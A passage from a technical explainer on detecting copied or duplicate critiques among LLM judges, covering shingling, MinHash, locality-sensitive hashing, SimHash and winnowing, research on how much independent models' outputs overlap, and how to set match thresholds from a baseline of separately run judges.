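| Identical except for ten well-spaced words | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
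| Only a 60-word passage in common | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Editing a word changes every shingle that includes it. In a 100-word critique, ten well-spaced edits change 50 of the 96 five-word shingles, so the two versions share 46 of their 146 distinct shingles. The same edits change 80 of the 93 eight-word shingles. A passage shared word for word loses only a few shingles at its ends when the shingles are longer, so its score changes little.

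In the five-word column, a copy with one word in ten changed scores 0.32, while two critiques that share only a template score 0.41, so no threshold on the raw score could flag the copy without also flagging the other pair. Stripping the template is a better fix than using shorter shingles. Shorter shingles put the two scores in the right order, but they also pick up more chance matches, because phrases like "the answer is" appear in almost every critique.

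Runs of five words are a common compromise, and Metales and colleagues used them for news. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) used eight words, between the five and ten of earlier studies. The search for plagiarised referee reports showed that a single shared run of five words means very little, but the score depends on how many such runs are shared.

Schleimer and colleagues report that for each type of document there is a shingle length at which most matches come from copying, and that slightly shorter shingles produce many obvious false alarms. They concluded this informally from MOSS's results on sample data. The finding may not hold for language models, which can produce the same long phrase independently. An operator can easily run the search with shingles of three, five and eight words and read the matches each length adds.

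### How MinHash estimates the overlap

Software can store every shingle and compute every score exactly for a few hundred critiques, but the shingles of millions of texts take up too much space. MinHash replaces each text's shingles with a short list of numbers, from which the software can estimate the Jaccard similarity of any two texts.

A hash function turns a shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. The software applies the function to every shingle in a critique and keeps only the smallest result. It then repeats this with other hash functions. With 64 functions, each critique, long or short, gets a fingerprint of 64 numbers.

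The two critiques with the 60-word template show why this works. Before stripping, they have 136 different shingles between them, 56 of which occur in both. Under any one hash function, each of the 136 is equally likely to get the smallest number. If the shingle that gets it is one of the 56 shared ones, it is the smallest in both critiques, so their MinHash values agree. Otherwise, it occurs in only one critique, and the other critique's smallest number is larger, so the values differ. The values therefore agree with probability 56/136, which is the Jaccard similarity.

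The same argument works for any two sets of shingles. The probability that their MinHash values agree is J, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both sets. The argument assumes only that different shingles get different hash values, and collisions are rare when the hash function has a large enough range.

The software estimates J as the share of hash functions on which two critiques agree. The critiques agree on each function independently with probability J, so with k functions the standard error of the estimate is the square root of J(1 − J)/k, and halving it takes four times as many functions. If J is 0.6 and k is 64, the standard error is about 0.06. A pair with a true similarity of 0.6 will usually get an estimate between 0.54 and 0.66, but about one such pair in twenty will get an estimate below 0.48 or above 0.72.

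Broder used a slightly different scheme, in which he put the shingles in one random order and kept a fixed number of the smallest values. He thought 100 values reasonable and 200 "more than enough". He was looking for near-identical web pages, so it hardly mattered whether a pair scored 0.90 or 0.94. An error of 0.05 matters more to an operator comparing scores with a threshold of 0.6, who can avoid it by computing the score from the full text.

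### Searching without comparing every pair

MinHash makes each comparison quick but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Leskovec calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and that comparing them all at a million pairs per second would take five days. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing most pairs of critiques. The software divides each MinHash fingerprint into b bands of r values, then sorts the critiques into buckets by the contents of each band. Two critiques become a candidate pair if their fingerprints match on every value in at least one band, which puts them in the same bucket. The software never compares pairs that have no band in common.

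The chance of finding a pair depends on its Jaccard similarity, J. Each value agrees with probability J, so all r values in a band agree with probability J^r. A band fails to match with probability 1 − J^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The pair therefore becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 values | 20 bands of 5 values |
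|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |

With b bands of r values each, the probability that a pair becomes a candidate rises most steeply around a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 for 14 bands of eight and 0.55 for 20 bands of five. An operator who used the first setting and reported "all pairs above 0.6" would miss about four in five of the pairs at 0.6, with no sign of the omission in the output. The edited copy with ten changed words, which has a similarity of 0.32, would almost never become a candidate under the first setting and would become one only about 6 percent of the time under the second.

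*Finding Similar Items* advises choosing bands that set the threshold below the similarity of interest if it is important not to miss pairs. This produces more candidates to check. Candidates need checking in any case, because some dissimilar pairs will match on a band by chance. The software can compare the complete fingerprints first, then the texts of the pairs that remain.

### Exact hashes, SimHash and winnowing

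The simplest fingerprint is a single hash of the whole text. Identical critiques get the same hash, while changing one letter normally produces a completely different one. Schleimer and colleagues note that this reliably detects exact copies. Broder and colleagues fingerprinted each document in both its original and canonical forms, which separated exact duplicates from texts that differed only in formatting. Both fingerprints are worth computing for a panel because they take almost no compute and work on critiques too short for a meaningful similarity score.

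SimHash comes from a method for comparing vectors that Charikar (2002) proposed in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*. A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. You can turn a text into a vector by counting how often each word occurs in it. The vectors of two texts point in the same direction if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and are at right angles if the texts have no words in common.

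The software produces each bit of the fingerprint by picking a random plane through the point where the arrows start and recording which side of the plane the text's arrow is on. The plane separates two arrows only if it passes between them, so two texts get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between their arrows in radians. With many random planes, the number of differing bits gives an estimate of θ. Texts with no words in common still agree on about half their bits, so 50 percent agreement corresponds to no similarity.

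Scattered edits change a SimHash of single words much less than they change a set of shingles. If two 100-word critiques use each word once and differ in ten scattered words, their word vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and their fingerprints agree on about 86 percent of bits. Their Jaccard similarity with five-word shingles would be 0.32. But this version of SimHash ignores word order, as the cosine score for referee reports does, so among critiques of the same item it would probably flag many that merely agree. Charikar's method also accepts vectors that record shingles instead of words, which would restore some of the order.

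MinHash and SimHash both summarise the text as a whole, so they can miss a single copied paragraph in a long critique. Part of this problem can't be solved with a similar hash. Charikar shows that no hash can have values that agree with probability equal to the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared elements divided by the size of the smaller set, or equivalently the larger of the two containments. Suppose Judge D pastes together the critiques of Judges E and F, which have nothing in common. The overlap coefficient is 1 for D and E and also for D and F, so the hash would always have to agree for both pairs. It would then always agree for E and F as well, although their coefficient is 0.

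Winnowing is another way to find copied passages. The software hashes every shingle in order and slides a window along the list of hashes. In each window it keeps the smallest hash, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. Neighbouring windows usually have the same minimum, so the list shrinks considerably. In an example from Schleimer and colleagues, a text with 17 hashes is reduced to five fingerprints when each window covers four hashes. For random data, winnowing with a window of w hashes keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all the hashes in the text.

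This selection guarantees that winnowing detects every shared run of words at least as long as the shingle plus the window, minus one. With five-word shingles and windows of four hashes, that minimum is eight words. Any eight-word run that two critiques share produces the same four hashes in a row in both. These fill a whole window, and since the choice depends only on what is in the window, the software keeps the same hash from both texts. Barring a hash collision, winnowing never reports a match shorter than one shingle.

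An older method kept every hash divisible by some fixed number. Broder used a version of it to estimate containment, and it also lets a short text match part of a long one. But it doesn't guarantee that a passage will get a fingerprint. Schleimer and colleagues calculated that, with random hashes, large windows and the same number of fingerprints, a given passage of the guaranteed length would have about a 13.5 percent chance of getting none. In half a million real web pages, they found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters where the method selected no hashes.

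Schleimer and colleagues store the position of each fingerprint, so MOSS can mark the matching passages in the original documents. They consider this far more useful than a percentage. They report that nobody had complained of a false match in years of service. This shows that the documents really contained the matching text, but not that somebody copied it.

### What happened on 1.6 billion web pages

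The theory behind these methods doesn't establish how often a match is a real duplicate. Henzinger tested MinHash with shingles against Charikar's method on 1.6 billion web pages from Google's crawler. She gave both methods the same storage per page and set them to find about the same number of correct pairs. A human evaluator then checked a random sample of nearly 2,000 pairs from each. A pair was correct if the pages differed only in trivial details such as a time stamp or a web address, and incorrect if their main content differed.

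| Pairs that the evaluator judged correct | Shingles with MinHash | Charikar's method |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 38% | 50% |
| Pages on the same site | 34% | 36% |
| Pages on different sites | 86% | 90% |

Charikar's method did better overall mainly because more of the pairs it found were on different sites. Both methods did badly on pairs within the same site. Pages on one site tend to share a lot of boilerplate and differ only in the central item, such as the product for sale. Critiques written to one template are similar in the same way.

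The two methods failed on different pages. In a large sample of pairs flagged by the shingle method, 19 percent came from a genetics database, and the evaluator rejected every one of those checked. The database's pages had 200 to 400 words and differed in 10 to 30 consecutive ones. A consecutive block changes only a few more shingles than it has words, so the pages still matched on the rest. Charikar's method flagged almost none of these pairs, but it wrongly matched pages from a British business directory that shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five, such as a phone number. Where those few words were scattered, they changed enough shingles for the shingle method to tell the pages apart.

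Henzinger then combined the methods by keeping only the pairs from the shingle search that also scored fairly high on Charikar's measure. This raised the share of correct pairs to 79 percent and kept 79 percent of the correct pairs the shingle search had found.

A panel's critiques can cause the same failure as the genetics pages. If each judge adds only one or two sentences to a long template, the sentences that matter make up a small part of a mostly shared text. Henzinger suggests removing boilerplate first, or using a slower and more careful method for pages on the same site. Her percentages won't carry over, because she used a heavily compressed version of the shingle method that grouped 84 MinHash values into six blocks and required two blocks to match. By the reasoning used for bands, even a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 would pass that test only about 42 percent of the time.

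### When to compare every pair

The 300 critiques in the earlier example, from three judges and 100 items, form 44,850 pairs. At Leskovec's rate of a million comparisons per second, checking them all takes less than a twentieth of a second. Software a thousand times slower would need only 45 seconds. For a collection this small, there is no reason to accept the sampling error of MinHash or the missed pairs of locality-sensitive hashing.

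Same-item pairs remain manageable at a much larger scale because their number grows only in proportion to the number of items. Ten judges form 45 pairs on each item, so grading 100,000 items produces 4.5 million same-item pairs, which take a few seconds to compare at the same rate. But the million critiques also form about 500 billion cross-item pairs, and the operator does need an index for those. It makes sense to compare all same-item pairs directly and use locality-sensitive hashing or winnowing only to find text that recurs across items.

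Between these sizes, the choice depends on how long the operator is willing to wait. Ten thousand critiques form about 50 million pairs, which take 50 seconds to compare at Leskovec's rate. A hundred thousand form 5 billion, which take nearly an hour and a half. An operator who searches once may be happy to wait, but one who checks every new batch against an old archive will probably want the index.

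For each pair it compares directly, the software can record whether the original or cleaned texts are identical, their Jaccard similarity, the containment in both directions, and the longest run of words they share. The longest run, which the software can compute exactly from the two texts, is useful because Jaccard similarity doesn't distinguish one copied passage from scattered stock phrases that supply the same number of shingles. The operator should also be able to see the shared passages side by side, with the stripped text visible in a different colour, because a few seconds of reading will often show that a high score came from a heading or quotation that the cleaning missed.

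## How much separate LLM judges overlap anyway

Judges that never see each other's critiques still share some wording, so overlap suggests copying only when it exceeds what separate judges would produce. This baseline overlap depends heavily on whether the critiques come from one model or two. Researchers have measured both cases, but mostly on open-ended writing tasks and reviews of scientific papers, and few counted shared runs of words.

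### One model, run twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the probability of token i as e^(y_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(y_j/T) over all tokens j, where y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Lowering T shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens.

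Judge A wrote "final amount" in its critique of the savings answer, but it could have written "final total". Suppose that at temperature 1 the model picks "amount" 70 percent of the time and "total" 30 percent. At temperature 0.2, the same scores give "amount" a 98.6 percent chance and "total" 1.4 percent. Two runs that reach this point would choose the same word 58 percent of the time at the higher temperature and 97 percent at the lower one. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

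Let q be the chance that two runs choose the same next token, given that they have agreed so far. If q is the same at every step, the runs stay identical for L tokens with probability q^L.

| Chance q that the next token repeats | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.005 | Below one in a billion |
| 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

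Small changes in q greatly affect how often long texts match. If q is 0.9, two fresh runs will almost never produce the same 200-token critique, so a match is reason to suspect a storage fault or copying. If q is 0.999, most pairs of runs will be identical, and a match isn't evidence of either.

In real text, q varies from word to word. After "instead of monthly, so the final amount is slightly too", the word "low" is nearly certain, while the first word of a critique may have many plausible options. Suppose a 200-word critique has ten well-spaced places where the model chooses evenly between two synonyms, and everything else is fixed. Two runs will match completely about once in a thousand times (0.5^10), but on average they will differ in five words. With five differences, they share 171 of their 221 distinct five-word shingles, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.77. Two runs of one model can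 therefore overlap heavily even when an exact match is very unlikely. The overlap would be much lower if an early choice led one run to discuss a different problem.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text in practice. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared several programs that ChatGPT wrote for each problem. The programs were more alike at temperature zero than at the default of 1, but they still differed on some problems. The cause was disputed at the time, and one possible cause was rounding. A chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Everything after that token may then differ too.

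*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) also attributes varying outputs to hardware, such as graphics processors running many calculations at once, and notes that GPT-5 didn't let users set the temperature. When the researchers ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements, its success rate stayed close to 96 percent. For 33 of them, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, although the cases themselves may have differed. A judge could similarly give consistent verdicts but word them differently each time.

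Both studies looked at code and tests, so they don't measure how often a critique would repeat word for word. They do show that identical critiques are unremarkable if one model wrote both at a low temperature, but that different critiques don't prove the judges are different models.

### The dispute over an "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that different models write alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time, and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each at temperature 1. They then compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have a cosine similarity close to 1.

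When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers, which usually responded to different requests, scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the answers shared wording as well. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave the same motto when asked for one for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

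These examples are less of a problem for a text search than they seem. The first iPhone phrase is five words long, so it would count as a single five-word shingle, and the request had asked for "bold designs". The identical motto has only nine words, and both models came from the same developer. Still, the examples show that separate models can produce the same short text word for word, so it makes sense to be careful with one-sentence critiques.

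Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. An answer about a fictional religion has nothing in common with one about doubling the oxygen in the air, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They argue for a stricter comparison with pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

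A reanalysis of the original study's data, which included answers from 43 models, used two methods to find pairs of answers with different main ideas. One method grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the other had a language model label each answer's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by the first method and 0.70 for pairs found by the second. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence.

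Some convergence remains under this test. In the original study, 61 percent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the models often repeated the same ideas. Of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, as did 90.2 percent of those in the original study's data.

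Nobody knows how often people would give matching answers, though they too have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They note that identical answers are common whenever a question has few likely answers. People asked to complete "as busy as a" would often agree too.

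The two teams largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what to compare them with. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model, which is consistent with the earlier result. Anyone running a panel of judges also has to choose a comparison. The fair one for two critiques of the same item is another same-item pair from judges known to have worked separately.

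### Similar meaning, different words

Embedding scores reveal little about wording, which shingling measures. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated wording from embedding similarity by applying 25 measures to answers from 18 models. Each model answered each of 279 open-ended requests at least 30 times, again at temperature 1.

The most relevant of their measures is BLEU, originally developed for checking machine translations. It calculates the share of one text's single words that also occur in the other text, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and applies a penalty if the first text is shorter than the other. Judge A's and Judge B's critiques of the savings answer have 18 words each and differ in one, so the shares are 17/18, 15/17, 13/16 and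 11/15, and the BLEU score is 0.84. Qiu and colleagues report 1 minus the score as a distance, which would be 0.16 for this pair.

| Average distance | Same model, same request | Different models, same request | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 |

Two models' answers to the same request are almost as similar as two answers from a single model when measured by embeddings. Their similarity is much closer to that of random pairs when measured by BLEU, which averages 0.163 within a model, 0.061 between models and 0.008 for random pairs. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, falls between embeddings and BLEU.

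Qiu and colleagues compare BLEU and embeddings by rescaling the distance between models so that random pairs score 0 and pairs from the same model score 1. On BLEU, pairs from different models score (0.992 − 0.939)/(0.992 − 0.837), or about 0.34. On embeddings, they score 0.91. Qiu and colleagues write that models "say similar things in different words".

Matches on five-word shingles should usually be rarer than the BLEU scores suggest, because BLEU also counts single words and short phrases that any two texts on one subject will share. The savings critiques, at 0.84, are far above the average for different models. But they are single sentences about one mistake, whereas the answers in the study were longer and had no fixed subject beyond the request.

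Even answers from the same model shared little wording at temperature 1, with an average BLEU score of 0.163. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found within a model therefore seems to lie more in ideas than in phrasing. A long verbatim match between two runs of the same model at this temperature would also need explaining, at least on an open-ended task.

Openings and closings were the most distinctive feature. A single model tended to begin its answers the same way each time, while the openings of different models differed almost as much as those of random pairs. If two supposedly different judges keep using the same unusual opening, and the template didn't ask for it, they may well be the same model under two names.

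The study also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on most measures that changed. Between models, the average embedding distance fell by 10 percent, while the BLEU distance rose by 1.2 percent and the ROUGE-L distance by 3.2 percent, so the models became more alike in overall meaning but slightly less alike in wording. Operators who measure normal overlap between judges should measure it again after an upgrade.

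Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.54 with BLEU and 0.42 with embedding similarity. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a high embedding score is weak evidence even that two texts make the same points.

### What AI reviewers have in common

Reviews of scientific papers resemble a judge's critiques more than metaphors and mottos do. Baumann and colleagues compared whole reviews of the same paper, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The average similarity was 0.811 among human reviews and 0.882 among AI reviews. The difference was clearer when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so polite summaries don't account for it.

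The embedding similarity of 0.811 between human reviews seems high for reviewers who mostly raise different problems. The reviews came from ICLR 2026, where, by Gusev's count, two reviews of the same paper shared only 12.0 percent of the problems on the shorter of their two problem lists. Much of the similarity must come from discussing the same paper.

Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 when written by humans, 0.553 when written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.646 when written by GPT-5.1. The gap was much smaller among reviews that people submitted to the conference, where those a detector classified as fully AI-generated averaged 0.486 and the rest averaged 0.467. The experiment's fixed instructions probably account for part of the difference.

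Stock phrases explain part of the similarity across papers. Claude's most common one, "how does the method handle", appeared in 13 of its 60 reviews, so 78 pairs of its reviews share a five-word shingle from habit alone. GPT-5.1's most common phrase, "if not, can you comment on", adds another 28 pairs among its reviews.

Separate judges also share words that come from the prompt. *Gen-Review* (2025) is a large collection of AI-written reviews whose prompts mentioned words such as "strength", "novelty" and "clarity". Each of these words appeared in more than 99 percent of the reviews.

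Review forms can affect which points people raise as well as their vocabulary. In 2023, ICLR's form had a separate field on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Gusev found that deleting this field's text from the reviews lowered the share of common problems by 1.1 percentage points. As a check, he deleted the questions field from the 2024 reviews, and the share fell by only 0.2 points. When every judge has to grade the same few qualities, the rubric probably has a similar effect, and perhaps a larger one, since it usually governs the whole critique.

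### Shared criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides the most direct comparison of what AI reviewers say. It covers 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, each with human reviews and reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers split the reviews into single criticisms and compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. Two criticisms matched if they described the same fault in the same part of the paper. Criticisms matched in 20.9 percent of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4 percent of pairs from two human reviewers, and 5.1 percent of pairs from one AI and one human reviewer.

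The sixfold gap is partly due to the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. If two reviewers share half their criticisms, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5 percent) when each lists four, but only 4 of 64 match (6.25 percent) when each lists eight.

Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives a rough correction. A typical AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review (0.209 × 4.2), and a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's (0.034 × 8.8), so the gap is closer to threefold. But the calculation also suggests that most of one AI reviewer's criticisms have a counterpart in another's review.

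Gusev found the same tendency in submitted reviews. The share of problems that two ICLR reviews of the same paper had in common rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. He used a detector of AI-written text to check how much of this was associated with AI use. In 2027, two reviews that the detector flagged shared 27.5 percent of their problems on average, while two unflagged reviews shared 14.5 percent. Some of that difference comes from the papers themselves. Within the same paper, flagged pairs overlapped 3.0 percentage points more than unflagged pairs in 2024 and 2025, and 4.5 points more in 2026 and 2027.

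The higher overlap between flagged reviews could have come from style, if criticisms are easier to match when a language model has phrased both. Gusev tested this by having a model rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 papers from before ChatGPT. The measured overlap rose by 0.5 points when the model only polished the language, and by 0.9 when it wrote each review afresh from a list of the criticisms. Neither change was clearly different from zero, and both were well below the gaps between flagged and unflagged pairs. So the flagged reviews do seem to raise more of the same problems. The test counted shared problems, not shared phrases, so it doesn't show how much common wording a model introduces when it rewrites two people's reviews.

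The reviews also shared specific criticisms. When Gusev counted only criticisms that named something concrete in the paper, such as a table or a dataset, the overlap in 2027 was still 20.6 percent. The overlap in problems nearly doubled from 2026 to 2027, but the embedding similarity of reviews of the same paper rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 on a rescaled measure.

Gusev also cites *Do AI reviewers converge?* (Hou et al., 2026) as finding that AI-generated reviews are more alike than human ones.

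Training can increase overlap. On the review-diversity score in *ScholarPeer* (2026), committees of human reviewers get 0.43, the paper's own multi-agent system gets 0.31, and models fine-tuned to write reviews get only 0.01 to 0.02. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training models on AI-written reviews made their reviews more alike, both for the same paper and across the collection, though the experiment covered only one family of models. Still, operators often use judges fine-tuned for grading, and two judges trained on the same model's critiques could overlap far more than the general-purpose models in most of these studies.

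### Why an average is not enough

All these figures are averages or shares, but false alarms come from the rare honest pairs that are much more alike than average. If an operator checks 300 same-item pairs and 1 percent of honest pairs exceed the threshold, the operator will get about three false alarms. The operator can learn almost nothing about that 1 percent from the average. If 99 percent of pairs had a BLEU score of about 0.05 and the other 1 percent were identical, the average would be about 0.06, the same as Qiu and colleagues found between models.

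For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be 1 if every model kept to its own kind of answer, and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. The most similar answers are therefore concentrated in a few models but not confined to one. These figures are again based on embeddings, and nobody seems to have published the equivalent for long runs of shared words in critiques.

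The most similar pairs of critiques are unlikely to be spread evenly across items. A correct answer to an easy question leaves a judge little to say beyond "the answer is correct and complete", and several judges may write that. An essay with a dozen weaknesses gives them more to choose from. If most matches between independent judges come from a few easy items, an average over all items will hide them.

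Grading also differs from the open-ended tasks in ways that probably increase overlap. Qiu and colleagues removed instructions about style and format from their requests because such instructions would have made the answers alike. A rubric brings back those instructions and also narrows the subject, and there may be only one real mistake to report. The BLEU distance of 0.939 that they found between models is therefore probably too high for a panel's critiques, though no one can say by how much without measuring it on similar judges and items.

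Small changes to a prompt can also affect how similar the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of the metaphor request. Under the strongest of them, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, excluding answers whose main idea they couldn't classify. A baseline measured with one version of a rubric may therefore not hold for the next.

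### Which matches are still surprising

Despite these gaps, the studies rule out some kinds of match as evidence of copying. It is normal for two AI judges to raise the same point, even one specific to the item. Shared stock phrases and high embedding scores are weak evidence for the same reason. Long identical passages are also normal if the same model wrote both critiques at a low temperature, although the second critique then adds very little.

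A long run of the same specific words in critiques from two different models is much harder to explain. The formula q^L shows roughly why, if q now stands for the chance that the second model chooses the same next word as the first. At a q of 0.7, a given run of five words repeats 17 percent of the time, a run of ten about 3 percent, and a run of 20 less than once in a thousand times. These rates are invented. Two critiques also offer many places where a run could start, so a match somewhere is more likely than a match at one given place. But long runs should still be rare, because the probability falls so quickly with length.

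Length alone isn't enough to show copying or coordination, because some long runs are easy to predict. If both judges quote the same sentence from the answer or restate the rubric, q stays close to 1 throughout that passage. It is also close to 1 in a formulaic sentence that many models would finish the same way. The strongest evidence comes from matches in wording that neither the item nor the rubric supplies and that a model could easily have put differently, such as an odd comparison or a mistake about what the answer says.

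Overlap also depends on how different the models are. The two Qwen models that wrote the same motto had different names but came from one developer and carried the same release date. Two sizes of one model, or two models trained on the same third model's critiques, may overlap more than two unrelated models but less than one model run twice.

In the savings example, Judge C repeated all 18 words of Judge A's critique. If the two are different models and each word had a 70 percent chance of repeating, all 18 would repeat less than 0.2 percent of the time. At 90 percent per word, they would repeat 15 percent of the time, which would be unsurprising on a panel that grades a hundred items. There are few natural ways to describe that mistake, so ruling out the 90 percent figure would require seeing how other judges describe it when they work alone.

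## Setting a threshold and weighing a match

An operator can measure the baseline by having the judges work unable to see each other's text. A match that is rare in the baseline may still be a coincidence, because a large panel has many chances to produce one.

### Running the judges apart

To build the baseline, the operator gives every judge the panel's items again, with the same rubric, template, temperature and model version. Each judge runs in its own session, without a shared folder, conversation history or cache. The software then cleans and compares these critiques exactly as it does the panel's. If the rubric or the cleaning rules change, the operator needs to build a new baseline.

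Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, measured how often statistical tests for answer copying flag innocent pupils. They picked 100,000 pairs of Colombian pupils who had taken the same exam in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. Each test should have flagged one such pair in a thousand. One flagged between 1.7 and 2.6 per thousand, depending on the exam, and another between 0.7 and 2.2. The tests' formulas did not guarantee the intended error rate, and a rate measured on one exam did not hold for the next. Both problems are likely in tests for copied critiques too.

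The operator should keep a separate distribution of scores for each pair of judges, because Qiu and colleagues found that one model run twice shares more wording than two different models. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to evaluating systems that recognise people by their physical features, has a similar rule. Testers should leave out identical twins when measuring how often a system confuses two people, because twins produce a different distribution of scores. Two judges that run on one model are comparable to twins. The operator can't leave them out, since they may well sit on the real panel, but can avoid averaging their scores with those of other pairs.

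As an invented example, suppose five judges form ten pairs. Nine pairs match by coincidence on 0.2 percent of items, and the tenth, in which both judges run on the same model, matches by coincidence on 30 percent. The average is about 3.2 percent, which is 16 times too high for the nine pairs and 9 times too low for the tenth. An operator who used this average as the expected rate for every pair would miss copying among the nine pairs and wrongly accuse the tenth.

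The operator sets the threshold from the upper tail of each distribution. With 1,000 items and an acceptable false-match rate of 0.2 percent, the threshold for a pair of judges goes between their second and third highest scores. This method is simple but imprecise, because it depends on only two pairs of critiques. Two matches in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent. Pooling several pairs of judges gives a steadier estimate, but only if their models are unrelated and their distributions are similar.

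The exact threshold may not matter much. Metales and colleagues chose 0.6 for their news articles before labelling any pairs and never tuned it. When they tried 0.5 and 0.7, the share of articles linked to a copy only moved from 19.9 to 17.4 percent, because most copies were nearly identical and scored far above all three values. An operator can check whether the same is true of critiques by plotting the scores of isolated critiques beside those of deliberately copied ones. If the two groups overlap, a small change in the threshold will change the results a lot.

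An operator who tries several measures and shingle lengths, then keeps the combination with the fewest false matches, will underestimate the false-match rate, because that combination may have done well on those items by chance. It is better to choose the combination using some of the items and measure its false-match rate on the rest.

The baseline also covers only the innocent causes of overlap that were present when the judges ran separately. If the live system sometimes saves one judge's critique under another's name, the separate runs won't reproduce that fault. A match that is rare in the baseline therefore suggests that the two texts have a common source, but the cause could still be a storage error.

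### Why unrelated items make a poor baseline

Critiques of different items will overlap less than honest critiques of the same item, because they don't share a subject. Comparing them does provide many pairs without extra runs, since five judges and 1,000 items produce 5,000 critiques, which form about 12.5 million cross-item pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how misleading this can be for embeddings. Only one in 2,000 pairs of answers to different requests had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request. A threshold of 0.8 set on unrelated requests would therefore have produced at least 400 times the expected rate of false matches. The gap should be smaller for shingles, because a shared subject affects word sequences less than it affects embeddings, but it won't disappear. Cross-item pairs are the right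 baseline only for cross-item matches, such as a complaint about compound interest that appears in a critique of a history answer.

A publisher's threshold has the same defect. If IOP Publishing's checker compared all half a million reports that Holst mentions with one another, it covered about 125 billion pairs. Even if each of the nearly 2,500 flagged reports matched five others, only about one pair in ten million reached the 60 percent threshold. The threshold is therefore extremely strict for reports on different manuscripts, but this rate doesn't show how often two honest reports on the same manuscript would reach it.

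The cosine threshold of 0.75 that Labbé and colleagues used is also hard to apply to critiques. The average report length in their collections ranged from 251 to 530 words. Many critiques are much shorter, and one sentence about the only mistake in an answer can make up most of the text.

### How many pairs a rare error takes

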